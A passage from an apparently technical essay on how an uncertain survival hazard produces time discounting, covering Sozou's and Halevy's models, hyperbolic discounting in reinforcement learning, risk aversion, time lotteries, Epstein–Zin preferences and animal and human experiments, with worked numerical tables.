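Economists often treat a declining discount rate as a sign of inconsistency. An agent that restarts the same hyperbolic discount curve at every date may plan to wait for a large payoff, then take a smaller one when it becomes available.

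Sozou's agent need not do this, because each year it survives makes a high hazard less plausible. After s years without failure, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the weight on each hazard λ by exp(−λs), the chance that the agent would have lasted that long under it. The revised belief is again an exponential distribution, and its mean falls from k to k/(1+ks). An agent that began with an estimate of 15% would lower it to 6% after ten safe years.

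Suppose the agent must choose between a smaller payoff at date T and a larger one at date T+d. At the outset, it weights them by S(T) and S(T+d). After surviving to date s, it weights them by S(T)/S(s) and S(T+d)/S(s). S(s) cancels, so the weight of the later payoff relative to the earlier one is S(T+d)/S(T) at both dates. The table shows the calculation for 100 units due in year 10 and 150 units due in year 15.

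| When the agent chooses | Estimated hazard | 100 units in year 10 | 150 units in year 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15% | 40.0 | 46.2 | wait for 150 |
| Year 9, after updating | 6.4% | 94.0 | 108.5 | wait for 150 |
| Year 9, with the original prior | 15% | 87.0 | 78.9 | take 100 |

Only the agent in the last row reverses its plan. It has survived for nine years and learned nothing from it.

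Halevy proves more generally that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans if and only if its pure time preference discounts at a constant rate, whatever pattern the hazard follows. He credits the economist Omar Azfar, in *Rationalizing Hyperbolic Discounting* (1999), with showing that an agent with constant pure time preference and a constant hazard of unknown size appears more patient at longer delays but still chooses consistently.

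To put numbers on one of Halevy's examples, suppose that a fifth of all promises are empty and the rest are certain to be kept. An agent with no pure time preference would rather have 100 dollars now than a promise of 110 in a year, which is worth 88. It would also rather have a promise of 110 in eleven years than one of 100 in ten, because both come from the same promiser and carry the same risk. If the 100 dollars are really on offer after ten years, the agent knows that the promise was good and still prefers to wait for the 110. An experimenter who asked only about the first two choices might well predict that the agent would reverse its preference and take the 100. Halevy remarks that all the experiments he knew of had questioned people at a single date.

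Dasgupta and Maskin read Sozou's model differently, using the example of someone who plans in February to do seven hours of tax work on April 1 instead of eight hours on April 15. By late March the task has not gone away, so the estimated hazard is lower, and they conclude that this person should be even more determined not to postpone. But the hazard that matters is the one between April 1 and April 15, given that the task is still there on April 1. The person could already work out that hazard in February, and reaching late March does not change it. The model therefore predicts no change in the person's determination, though Dasgupta and Maskin are right that it cannot explain why people put off their taxes.

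Halevy also considers a true hazard that rises over time, as it does for an ageing body or a machine that wears out. The hazard starts at an unknown level and grows at a known rate. If the agent has an exponential prior over the starting level, its estimate of the hazard still falls over time whenever the prior's mean exceeds the growth rate. For a machine with a mean starting hazard of 15%, the estimate falls towards 8% if wear raises the hazard by 8% a year, but climbs towards 20% if wear raises it by 20% a year. Halevy offers this as a realistic model of human mortality, but the condition looks hard to meet with an exponential prior, because a young adult's risk of dying within a year is a small fraction of 1%, while adult mortality rises by several percent with each year of age. A much more dispersed prior would relax the condition.

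### When plans do reverse

The agent in the last row of the table reversed its plan because it kept returning to its original prior. Halevy, again citing Azfar, notes that Weitzman's unknown interest rate also leads to inconsistent choices. An agent learns something about its hazard by surviving a decade. If a planner is just as unsure about the interest rate after a decade, it has gained no such information, so its weights on the possible rates return to their original values.

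Another cause is the extra value that some people place on certainty. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2019) links this extra value to a bias towards the present, in people who regard only present consumption as certain and do not simply weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is that the agent doesn't know when a payoff will arrive and may get it early. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should be ripe in ten days, while the blackberries are worth 130 and should be ripe in twenty. Crows arrive at a known hazard of 5% a day. The raspberries have a 40% chance of ripening early, spread evenly over the ten days, and the blackberries have an 80% chance, spread evenly over the twenty.

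At the start the raspberries are worth 67.9 and the blackberries 75.3, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither has ripened by day nine, the raspberries are worth 95.3 and the blackberries 92.2, so the bird should switch. Much of the blackberries' appeal was the chance of an early harvest, and nine days of that chance have passed, while the raspberries are due the next day anyway. Without any chance of early ripening, the raspberries would have been the better choice from the beginning.

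This reversal is a sensible response to news, and a bird that foresaw it would have no reason to commit to its first choice. To explain truly inconsistent behaviour, Dasgupta and Maskin add that evolution may have turned the response into an urge, which leads an animal to choose badly when payoff dates are fixed. Time passing without incident is good news for both payoffs in Sozou's model, but in Dasgupta and Maskin's it is disappointing news, especially for the larger payoff.

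### A learning agent with an unknown hazard

Fedus and his co-authors applied Sozou's idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In their version, each episode has its own hidden hazard, drawn at the start from a known distribution. They prove that an agent that faces exponentially distributed hazards and does not discount assigns the same value to every action as an agent that faces no hazard and discounts by 1/(1+kt).

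The difficulty lay in learning those values. Standard methods use the fact that the value of a situation equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next situation, which holds only when γ is constant. Fedus and colleagues got around this by writing the hyperbolic curve as a mixture of exponential ones:

1/(1+kt) = ∫ w(γ)·γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1),

where γ runs from 0 to 1. The agent learns a separate set of values for each of several discount factors, all by the standard method, and adds them up using these weights. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had earlier approximated hyperbolic discounting with many exponential discounters in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009), though there the discounters voted on each action.

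Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in a small artificial world called Pathworld, where the agent picks one of several paths and may die before reaching the end. Path i gives a reward of i but takes i² steps. The hidden hazard averaged 5% per step. An agent that took 5% as the known hazard would choose path 3, but when the hazard is uncertain in this way, paths 4 and 5 are tied for best. The researchers trained an agent with hyperbolic discounting in the absence of danger, then compared its value estimates with the true values under danger. The mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single discount factor.

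The advantage shrank when the agent's prior was wrong. When the prior's mean hazard was twice the true one, the error was 0.493. When it was half the true one, the error was 0.814, worse than with the best single discount factor. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for an agent with a well-chosen constant γ of 0.975. The researchers conclude that hyperbolic discounting is the more robust choice. That seems fair compared with a badly chosen γ, but the margin over a good one is small.

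They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, and the modified agent outperformed the original in 14 of 19 Atari games. But a control agent that learned the same range of values and acted on ordinary exponentially discounted ones did about equally well. The improvement therefore appears to have come from learning about many time horizons at once, which helped train the network, rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

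Neither test shows how such an agent should behave as it gathers evidence of its safety. In Pathworld the agent makes only one decision. In a longer task it would apply the same curve from every new situation, which amounts to resetting its prior at each step. Schultheis and colleagues make the related criticism that the agent's policy is static, so it acts the same way however long it has survived.

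Their 2022 method has the planner keep track of elapsed time. With a gamma prior, the estimated hazard after t years is a/(b+t), which falls over time, and the planner uses this estimate to calculate the value of each situation at each time. A neural network takes the situation and the time as inputs and learns values that satisfy the resulting equation. They also addressed the reverse problem of inferring an agent's discount function from its decisions, and tested both methods on two simulated problems.

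Their analysis also shows that the exponential prior can give a steady income infinite value. At a known hazard of 15%, an income of one unit a year for as long as the agent survives is worth 1/0.15, or 6.7 units. Under the exponential prior with the same mean, the first hundred years are worth 18.5 units. The total grows without limit as later years are added, because the prior puts too much weight on hazards close to zero, under which the income would last almost forever. Schultheis and colleagues show that values stay finite for bounded rewards only if the gamma parameter a is greater than 1, and they chose examples that meet this condition. With a at 4 and the mean still at 15%, the income is worth 8.9 units.

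## How is risk aversion related to discounting?

The discount derived from a hazard does not depend on risk aversion. The agent that left 1,000 units in the ground at a 15% hazard was risk-neutral, and it left them only because waiting would have earned it less on average. A risk-averse agent would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble, so it may refuse to wait even when waiting would earn it more on average.

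Economists usually represent risk aversion with a concave utility function, u, which increases with the amount of a resource, but by less for the second hundred units than for the first. The agent then maximizes average utility instead of the average amount. If u is the square root, an even chance of 100 units or nothing has an average utility of 5. Receiving 25 units for certain also has a utility of 5, so 25 units is the gamble's certainty equivalent.

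### The two deposits with a concave utility

Let this agent own nothing, have no pure time preference and face a 10% annual hazard. The near deposit gives it an expected utility of

√100·exp(−0.1) = 9.05,

and the far one gives

√1,000·exp(−2) = 4.28.

The risk-averse agent takes the near deposit. At the same hazard, the risk-neutral agent chose the far one because its expected value was higher (135.3 against 90.5). The risk-averse agent's choice flips where exp(19λ) = √10, so its break-even hazard is ln(10)/38, or 6.1%, half the risk-neutral agent's 12.1%.

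Squaring the two utilities gives certainty equivalents of 81.9 and 18.3 units. A risk-neutral agent put exactly these values on the deposits at a hazard of 20%. More generally, if utility is x^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1 measuring risk aversion, a payoff R at time t has a certainty equivalent of

R·exp(−λt/(1−a)).

For the square root, a is one half, so the implied discount rate is twice the hazard rate. An observer who assumed the agent was risk-neutral would infer a discount rate of 20%, of which 10 points come from the average loss and 10 from risk aversion. Both parts disappear if the hazard does, so the agent would not discount a safe payoff, and it would prefer 1,000 units to 100 whatever the shape of its utility function.

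The doubling also depends on the agent starting with nothing. If it owns a stock of w units that it keeps whatever happens, a payoff R adds only √(w+R) − √w to its utility, and the hazard reduces the expected value of this gain.

| Safe stock (units) | Gain from near deposit | Gain from far deposit | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 31.62 | 6.1% |
| 100 | 4.14 | 23.17 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.54 | 13.10 | 11.3% |
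| 10,000 | 0.50 | 4.88 | 12.0% |

The wealthiest agent in the table has the same utility function as the poorest, but it behaves almost as if it were risk-neutral, because a smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. This holds only if the agent would keep its reserves even if it lost the deposit.

Failure may also leave the agent worse off than when it began. If failure has a utility of −K instead of zero, the break-even condition becomes exp(19λ) = (31.62+K)/(10+K), and a K of 10 lowers the threshold from 6.1% to 3.9%. A penalty of 100 units for each failed deposit would also lower a risk-neutral agent's threshold, from 12.1% to 9.0%. An observer who didn't know about the penalty might mistake the lower threshold for risk aversion.

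Some utility functions make failure infinitely bad. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent that has logarithmic utility and owns nothing assigns minus infinity to any plan that might leave it with nothing. It has no basis for choosing between the deposits whenever the hazard is positive. If it owns 100 safe units, it can compare the deposits, and the threshold is 6.5%.

### When risk aversion makes no difference, or makes an agent wait

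Risk aversion doesn't affect the agent's choice when the payoffs are the same size. If both deposits held 100 units, the agent would compare u(100)·exp(−λ) with u(100)·exp(−20λ). The u(100) cancels, so the choice depends only on the chance of arrival.

The effect of risk aversion also nearly disappears when the agent can spread its risk. Suppose the far deposit were split into 1,000 separate deposits of one unit each, and the near one into 100, all exposed to independent hazards of 10%. The agent would then expect about 135 units from the far group, give or take about 11, and about 90 from the near group. With square-root utility these are worth roughly 11.6 and 9.5, so the agent waits. Spreading removes most of the uncertainty about the total, but the average loss from waiting is as large as before.

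An observer can use this to distinguish the three reasons for taking the near deposit. In the table, the first and third agents are risk-neutral, and only the third has any pure time preference.

| Agent | Original choice | With both payoffs guaranteed | With many small independent deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% hazard | near | far | near |
| 10% hazard and square-root utility | near | far | far |
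| 15% pure time preference, no hazard | near | near | near |

The last test works only if the hazards are independent. Splitting a deposit does not protect against the agent's own destruction, because the agent would then lose every piece at once.

Risk aversion can make an agent save more for later if the risk falls on its other income. Suppose an agent with square-root utility and no pure time preference has 100 units this year and will certainly receive 100 next year. It has no reason to move anything between the years. If next year's income will instead be 0 or 200, with equal probability, the agent does best to save about 32 of this year's units, provided the savings are safe, so that it has something if it earns nothing. It would look unusually patient to an observer. A risk-neutral agent would not care how much it saved, since the average income is still 100. The result requires a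 utility function whose slope falls quickly at first and more slowly later, as the square root's does.

### Uncertain dates

So far we have considered uncertainty about whether a payoff arrives, but an agent may also mind not knowing when it will arrive. Economists call a fixed prize with a random delivery date a time lottery.

Consider an agent that discounts at 10% a year. A payoff due in exactly twenty years is worth exp(−2), or 0.135 of its full value. If it will come after either ten or thirty years, with equal probability, the average wait is still twenty years, but the payoff is worth

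½·exp(−1) + ½·exp(−3) = 0.209,

as much as a certain payoff in 15.7 years. Arriving ten years early adds 0.233 to the value, while arriving ten years late takes away only 0.086, because most of the value has gone by then.

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The same inequality is why an agent unsure of its hazard put a higher value on the far deposit.

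An agent with concave utility still prefers the uncertain date, however strongly it dislikes gambling over amounts. The prize is the same on every date, so u(R) cancels when the two dates are compared. The preference is the same whether the 10% discount rate comes from impatience or from a constant hazard, and it doesn't depend on the discounting being exponential. On Sozou's hyperbolic curve with k at 15%, the uncertain date is worth 0.291 and the certain one 0.250.

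A rising hazard can reverse the preference. For the machine that wears out, with survival function exp(−(t/10)²), a payoff due in four years has an 85.2% chance of arriving. If it is equally likely to be due in two or six years, the chance is 82.9%. An agent with no risk aversion would choose the fixed date, because this curve bends downwards for about its first seven years. In *Time Lotteries*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) note that no discount function can keep falling, remain positive and bend downwards over an unlimited range of dates.

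### Why many people prefer a fixed date

*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020), by DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, reports an experiment with real payments in which almost all subjects departed at least once from the standard model, which predicts a preference for uncertain dates. According to the 2018 version, just under 200 people answered five questions, each a choice between two delivery schedules for the same prize. One choice was between $15 in two weeks and a 75% chance of getting it in one week with a 25% chance of getting it in five, which also averages two weeks. The longest delay was five weeks in one group and twelve in the other.

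Almost everyone departed from the model at least once, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems. If people tossed a coin for each answer, only 3% would pick the more uncertain date all five times. In the study, 2.9% of the long-delay group and 9.9% of the short-delay group did so. The short-delay group chose the less uncertain date 48% of the time, about what indifference would produce, and people could easily be indifferent to a few weeks' difference in when they receive 15 dollars.

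The comparison between the groups is more informative because longer delays should make the uncertain date more attractive to a standard discounter. Instead, the group with long delays chose the less uncertain date more often, 61% of the time. People who were more averse to ordinary gambles also tended to avoid uncertain dates, which the standard model doesn't explain. Surveys using hypothetical payments have produced conflicting results. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (Pan, 2022) reports that most of the business owners and managers in one survey preferred the uncertain date, while another survey, of 146 managers, had the opposite result.

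One explanation is that people are risk-averse about discounted value itself. DeJarnette and colleagues start from the usual assumptions about riskless choices over time, add the usual assumptions about gambles, and find that together they do not imply the standard model. They imply a more general one, in which an agent maximizes the average of

φ(β^t·u(x)),

where x is the prize, β is the discount factor for each period of delay, and φ is some increasing function. The standard model is the special case in which φ is a straight line. If φ is the logarithm, value falls in a straight line with time and the agent does not care about uncertainty over dates. It prefers fixed dates exactly when φ is more concave than the logarithm.

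The drawback is that an agent whose φ is more concave than the logarithm may violate stochastic impatience, which DeJarnette and colleagues define as a preference for pairing the larger prize with the earlier date. For example, a stochastically impatient person prefers an even chance of 100 dollars today or 20 tomorrow to an even chance of 20 today or 100 tomorrow. Most people would probably agree with that choice.

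The conflict is easier to see if "tomorrow" becomes "in ten years", with a discount rate of 10% a year and u(x) = x. In present value, the first gamble then pays 100 or 7.4 and the second pays 20 or 36.8. The first has the higher average but also the worst outcome. With φ(z) = ln z, both have a certainty equivalent of 27.1. With φ(z) = −1/z, which is more concave, the certainty equivalent is 13.7 for the first and 25.9 for the second. The risk aversion that makes this agent prefer a fixed date also makes it choose the second gamble, which pairs the large prize with the long wait.

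The 2020 paper proves that the conflict extends well beyond this model. In a very broad class of models, covering many forms of discounting and many departures from expected utility, an agent that prefers a fixed date even once must also violate stochastic impatience somewhere. DeJarnette and colleagues offer two ways out. The first is to give up stochastic impatience. The second is to keep the independence assumption for gambles within one period but drop it across periods. (Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.)

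A model that follows the second route replaces the gamble at each date with its certainty equivalent and then discounts. With square-root utility, a 50% chance of a prize is worth a quarter of the prize. If the agent discounts certain amounts at 10% a year without further curvature, a prize that is equally likely to come after ten or thirty years is worth ¼·exp(−1) + ¼·exp(−3), or 0.104. A prize that is certain to come after twenty years is worth 0.135, so the agent now prefers the fixed date. The agent also satisfies stochastic impatience, since it values the first of the two gambles at 26.8 and the second at 14.2.

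Pan finds a third solution, which is to allow some future bias. An agent has future bias if it is indifferent between a smaller, earlier payoff and a larger, later one, but prefers the smaller one when both are delayed by the same amount. When the discount doesn't depend on the size of the prize, this means the discount rate rises with delay. Pan's worked example uses the discount function d^(t^a), where d is between 0 and 1 and a is greater than 1. This function has the same form as the survival function of the machine that wears out. For an agent that discounts only because of risk, a rising hazard may therefore be the simplest reason to prefer a fixed date. A rising hazard is less likely to explain that preference in people waiting for 15 dollars from a university laboratory. Experimental evidence on whether people show future bias is mixed.

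### Separating risk aversion from the wish for even consumption

The standard model uses one utility curve to represent attitudes both to risk and to uneven consumption over time. With square-root utility, an even chance of consuming 100 units or nothing is as good as consuming 25 for certain. By the same arithmetic, without risk or discounting, consuming nothing this year and 100 units next year is as good as consuming 25 in both years.

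An agent might strongly dislike risk but readily accept lean years followed by rich ones. Economists measure these two attitudes separately. Relative risk aversion, α, is 0.5 for an agent with square-root utility and higher for more cautious agents. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, is the percentage by which an agent raises later consumption relative to earlier consumption when the return on waiting rises by 1%. An agent that insists on even consumption has a low ψ. In the standard model, α always equals 1/ψ. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, see no compelling reason for this, and they cite a large literature in which fitting the data requires an α well above 1/ψ.

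Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, separated the two by calculating value in two steps. In the most widely used version, the agent first reduces the uncertain value of its situation in the next period, V′, to a certainty equivalent:

μ = [E(V′^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)),

where E denotes the average over possible outcomes. It then combines μ with its present consumption c:

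V = [(1−β)·c^(1−1/ψ) + β·μ^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

Risk aversion affects only the first step, and the preference for even consumption affects only the second. These formulas do not apply when α or ψ equals 1. If α equals 1/ψ, the model gives the same choices as the standard model.

The formulas also show how risk aversion can change the discount that a hazard produces. Let the agent be destroyed in each period with probability p, after which its value is zero, and let both α and 1/ψ be below 1. Then μ equals (1−p)^(1/(1−α))·V′, and the weight on the future in the second step becomes

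β·(1−p)^θ, with θ = (1−1/ψ)/(1−α).

A hazard λ therefore adds θλ to the discount rate. In the standard model θ is 1, so the hazard adds λ. If α is 0.5 and 1/ψ is 0.25, θ is 1.5 and a 10% hazard adds 15 percentage points. Swapping the two values makes θ two thirds, and the same hazard adds only 6.7 points. The amount added depends on how risk-averse the agent is compared with its wish for even consumption.

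When α is above 1, even a small chance of ending with zero reduces μ to zero, as with the logarithm earlier, so the agent gives the future no weight. Financial economists mostly use values of α far above 1. Dillenberger and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate with an α of 9.67 and a ψ of 2.18. Applying such a model to an agent that might be destroyed requires deciding how much value is left after destruction, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

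Separating the two attitudes has side effects. If α is greater than 1/ψ, an Epstein–Zin agent will give up some consumption to learn its future early, even when it can't act on the information. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, cite a calculation in which people with one common set of parameters would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to learn early. Dillenberger and colleagues add that the model satisfies stochastic impatience only if 1 > α ≥ 1/ψ or 1 < α ≤ 1/ψ. All the applications they know of fall outside these ranges.

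Taking certainty equivalents date by date avoids both problems, but the agent may later want to abandon its plan. Kubler and colleagues study an investor who uses this method with constant α and ψ. The investor's plans remain consistent if and only if the portfolio's certainty-equivalent return in each period does not depend on what happened earlier. In their simulations with an α of 10, departures from this condition reduced the investor's welfare by only about 1% when ψ was between 0.5 and 0.75, and by about 4% when ψ was 1.5.

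### Risk aversion about the length of life

All these models allow for some pure time preference through β. The rival to Yaari's model described earlier has no pure time preference, and *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (Bommier, 2006) traces that rival's discounting to risk aversion about the length of life.

Yaari's model adds up satisfaction over time, so it implies that a person is neutral towards gambles on the length of life, apart from any pure time preference, and indifferent to how risk is distributed over time. Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, calls this indifference a strong assumption, since people may well find a lasting fall in consumption worse than scattered good and bad years.

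Bommier instead applies a concave function φ to the satisfaction of the whole life:

φ(∫ u(c(t)) dt),

with the integral running from birth to death. If the date of death is certain, a moment of satisfaction counts equally whenever it comes.

Suppose a person is equally likely to live for one period or two. Each period lived brings one unit of satisfaction, and the person can add an extra unit in the first period, which makes the lifetime total 2 or 3. For extra satisfaction in the second period to be just as good, a person who is neutral about the length of life needs 2 units, because there is only a 50% chance of living to enjoy them. If φ is the square root, the person needs 2.6 units, since √1 + √4.6 is about equal to √2 + √3. More is needed because postponing the extra satisfaction adds nothing to the short life, where the total is already lowest, and adds to the long life, which is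 better to begin with. The person therefore discounts the second period by more than the chance of death alone.

With a constant hazard λ and constant consumption, the extra discount is easy to derive. Let φ(z) be −exp(−kz), which describes someone whose aversion to gambles on length of life is the same at every length. Satisfaction at time t counts only in lives that last beyond t, so its weight is proportional to

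∫ λ·exp(−λT)·exp(−kuT) dT,

where T is the length of life and runs from t upwards. The integral is proportional to exp(−(λ+ku)t). The discount rate is therefore λ + ku, and the extra term ku is exactly the person's risk aversion about length of life.

If the hazard λ is 2% and ku is 3%, the person discounts at 5%, as does a person in Yaari's model with the same hazard and a pure time preference of 3%. Lowering the hazard can generally help an observer tell the two models apart, but not here, because at a hazard of 1% both people discount at 4%. Making the date of death certain does distinguish them, because the first person then stops discounting while the second still discounts at 3%.

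In his 2007 paper, Bommier states that, in general, the discount rate exceeds the hazard rate if mortality is above zero, φ is strictly concave, and u is positive (each extra moment of life is worth having). The more concave φ is, the higher the discount rate. In Yaari's model, making u more concave doesn't raise the discount rate. This is consistent with the result for the two deposits, where utility also shrank at the rate λ. The concave u lowered the break-even hazard there only because it made 1,000 units worth less than ten times as much as 100.

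In the 2006 paper, the shape of the discount curve also approximately follows the form of the risk aversion. Constant risk aversion leads to exponential discounting, and hyperbolic risk aversion leads to hyperbolic discounting.

*Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* reports a survey of Americans in which roughly 75% of respondents were not neutral towards gambles on the length of life. This is some evidence against the neutrality assumed in Yaari's model, but it doesn't by itself support extra discounting, because people who like such gambles aren't neutral either. With a convex φ, they would discount the future by less than their chance of dying.

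## Do animals, people and resource owners behave this way?

Unlike the agents described so far, pigeons do not calculate their risks, and most people probably don't either, but both may act as if they did, through evolved habits or rough judgement. Ecologists, psychologists and economists have looked for this discounting for risk in animals that refuse to wait for food, in students choosing between payments, and in owners of forests and oil fields.

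### Animals that will not wait for food

In the usual experiment, a hungry pigeon or rat chooses many times between a little food soon and more food a few seconds later. Experimenters normally add a pause after the food, so every trial takes equally long and an animal that waits eats more over the session. The animals mostly do not wait. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate that food loses 75% of its value to pigeons in the first second of delay. It also describes three experiments in which the larger reward was three times the smaller. On average, rats chose the larger reward 20% of the time and pigeons 3%. In one experiment, pigeons collected only 34.6% of the food they could have had.

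Kagel, Green and Caraco (1986), in *When foragers discount the future*, suggested that discounting might be an adaptive response to an uncertain environment, even though it makes animals give up so much food. A wild bird that waits may lose its food to a flockmate, bad weather or a predator that scares the bird away, or its prey may escape. Ecologists call this idea discounting by interruptions. As with the deposits, a constant interruption rate λ would make the food's value fall exponentially with the wait.

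The difficulty is that λ would have to be very large. For food to lose 75% of its value in one second, λ would have to be ln(4), or about 1.39 interruptions per second. A bird would then have about one chance in a million of getting through a ten-second wait without an interruption. Even if food lost only half its value every three seconds, the bird would have the same chance of getting through a minute.

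The risk of death can explain almost none of this. A small bird with an even chance of surviving the year faces an average hazard of about 0.00000002 per second, which is about sixty million times too low. Even if feeding were ten thousand times as dangerous as the rest of the bird's life, the risk of dying within a few seconds would be negligible. So the interruptions would have to be thefts, escapes and other losses that leave the bird alive.

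Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, report that biologists have many casual observations of such losses but almost no rigorous data on how often they happen. They think the required rates are probably much higher than those in nature, though field measurements could still prove them wrong.

A constant hazard also predicts the wrong pattern of choices. Kagel and his co-authors give the most weight to an earlier finding that animals prefer the smaller reward when both waits are short, but the larger one when both are long. Under a constant hazard, adding the same delay to both options multiplies their values by the same factor, so the preference should not change. Sozou's hyperbolic curve allows the change but requires an even higher hazard. For food to keep 25% of its value after one second, 1/(1+k) must equal 0.25, so the average hazard, k, must be three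 interruptions per second. An animal that started with this belief and updated it would also grow more patient after a few hundred uninterrupted trials.

Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008), in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, noticed that none of the many experiments on animal impatience had included interruptions, so they ran one that did. Captive blue jays chose between small, quick rewards and larger, delayed ones while the researchers varied how often interruptions came and how long they lasted. The jays' choices did not support the hypothesis.

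This is the most direct test, but it covers one captive species and can only rule out the idea that jays adjust their patience to the dangers around them. Jays that did so should have responded to the new interruption rates. Evolution may instead have given them a fixed dislike of waiting, suited to the dangers their ancestors faced, in which case they might not respond to interruption rates in a laboratory.

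Another explanation doesn't involve risk. According to *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, a critical review, animals may be trying to get as much food per minute as they can but not fully counting the pause after eating. Suppose a rat can have one pellet after 1 second or three after 10 seconds. Every trial lasts 30 seconds, so waiting triples its food. But if the rat ignores the pause, the small reward seems to give one pellet per second and the large one only 0.3. The small reward looks better as long as the rat counts less than about a tenth of the pause.

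This explanation has experimental support. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* cites studies in which animals discounted less when a signal marked the length of the pause, or when a small reward came at the end of it. Neither change makes the delayed food any safer, so it is hard to see why either would weaken a response to risk.

Animals are also more patient in tasks that resemble natural foraging, where they decide how long to keep feeding in one place before moving to the next. *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* compared the two kinds of task in the same monkeys, which switched between them within a session. The monkeys presumably faced the same danger throughout, yet their patience depended on the task. Trouble learning the timing seems a simpler explanation than danger, though monkeys may associate different dangers with different tasks.

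Some animals also store food for much later. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* starts from the argument that animals should give less weight to gains that may never arrive, but found no sign of this in how the birds hid their food. A null result in one species is weak evidence, but it suggests that the steep discounting seen in the laboratory isn't a general feature of how animals treat the future. Kagel and colleagues could not tell in 1986 whether the preference for immediate food was an adaptation to uncertainty or a limit on the animals' ability to forage efficiently. The later evidence favours the second explanation, at least for delays of a few seconds.

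### What happens when immediate rewards become risky?

Experimenters can add risk directly by telling people the exact probability of a payment. Keren and Roelofsma (1995), in *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice*, asked separate groups to choose between 100 Dutch guilders and 110 guilders four weeks later. For some groups the earlier payment was immediate, and for others it was 26 weeks away. The researchers also varied the probability that people would receive the payment they chose. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the smaller, earlier amount.

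| Chance of payment | 100 now rather than 110 in 4 weeks | 100 in 26 weeks rather than 110 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% |

The first row shows present bias, an extra preference for a reward that is available immediately. In the last row, this bias has almost disappeared. Impatience alone can't explain the change, because anyone who prefers a certain 100 now to a certain 110 later should also prefer an even chance of 100 now to an even chance of 110 later. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the comparison is between different groups of people. Weber and Chapman later replicated the result, also with hypothetical choices.

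One explanation is that people never regarded the later payment as certain. Epper and Fehr-Duda, in *Risk in Time* (2024), assume that something may always go wrong before a delayed payment arrives, and that people do not weight outcomes by their probabilities. Instead they use a weighting function w(p) with the property that, when p is larger than q and both are reduced by the same factor c,

w(p)/w(q) > w(cp)/w(cq).

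Scaling two probabilities down by the same factor makes their weights more alike. A person who weights probabilities this way cares a great deal about the difference between 100% and 98%, and much less about the difference between 50% and 49%. One function with this property is w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)).

Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a week, and the person has no pure time preference and values money in proportion to its amount. The 110 guilders have a 98% chance of arriving after four weeks, so a person who weighted outcomes by their probabilities would value them at 107.8 and wait. With this weighting function they are worth only 95.5, and the person takes the 100. If the probability of each payment is halved, the values are 43.5 now and 47.3 later, so the person waits. If both payments are instead delayed by 26 weeks, the values are 69.7 and 74.7, and the person again waits. This small, constant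 hazard reproduces the majority's choice in five of the six groups. The exception is the group with a 90% chance of payment and an immediate option, where the model predicts waiting but 54% took the 100.

Epper and Fehr-Duda use the same two assumptions to explain seven experimental findings. One is that people discount more when they consider a long delay in parts. In the example above, 100 guilders due in a year are worth 60.1 if the person considers the year as a whole, but 48.6 if they discount for one half-year and then for the other. Researchers cannot observe the hazard directly, so they might choose whatever value fits the data. But Epper and Fehr-Duda also asked people how uncertain they thought the future was, and the answers were related to the hazards estimated from each person's choices.

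Present bias alone doesn't prove this explanation right. *Strotz meets Allais*, a reply correcting earlier work on the link between present bias and uncertainty, shows that a person's impatience can diminish with delay without any special preference for certainty.

### Is it certainty or the present that people prefer?

In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) had 80 students in San Diego make 84 decisions each about real money. In each decision, a student divided 100 tokens between a payment in one week and a payment four or eight weeks after that. Tokens were worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the earlier one. The researchers sent personal cheques to the students' locked campus mailboxes, and all 80 students said they believed they would be paid.

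In one condition, both payments were certain. In another, each had a 50% chance of being sent, decided by dice at the end of the session. The standard model predicts that students will divide their tokens the same way in both conditions, because the probabilities scale both sides of the trade-off equally. But 85% of the students departed from this prediction at least once, and those students did so in about 11 of 14 decisions.

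The researchers then made only one payment certain. When the earlier payment had a 100% chance and the later one 80%, students put about 15 percentage points more of their budget into the earlier payment than when the chances were 50% and 40%. When only the later payment was certain, they shifted about 16 points towards it. Present bias can't explain a shift towards the later payment, and no payment in the experiment was immediate. When both payments were uncertain, the students behaved much as the standard model predicts. Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that people have a direct preference for certainty.

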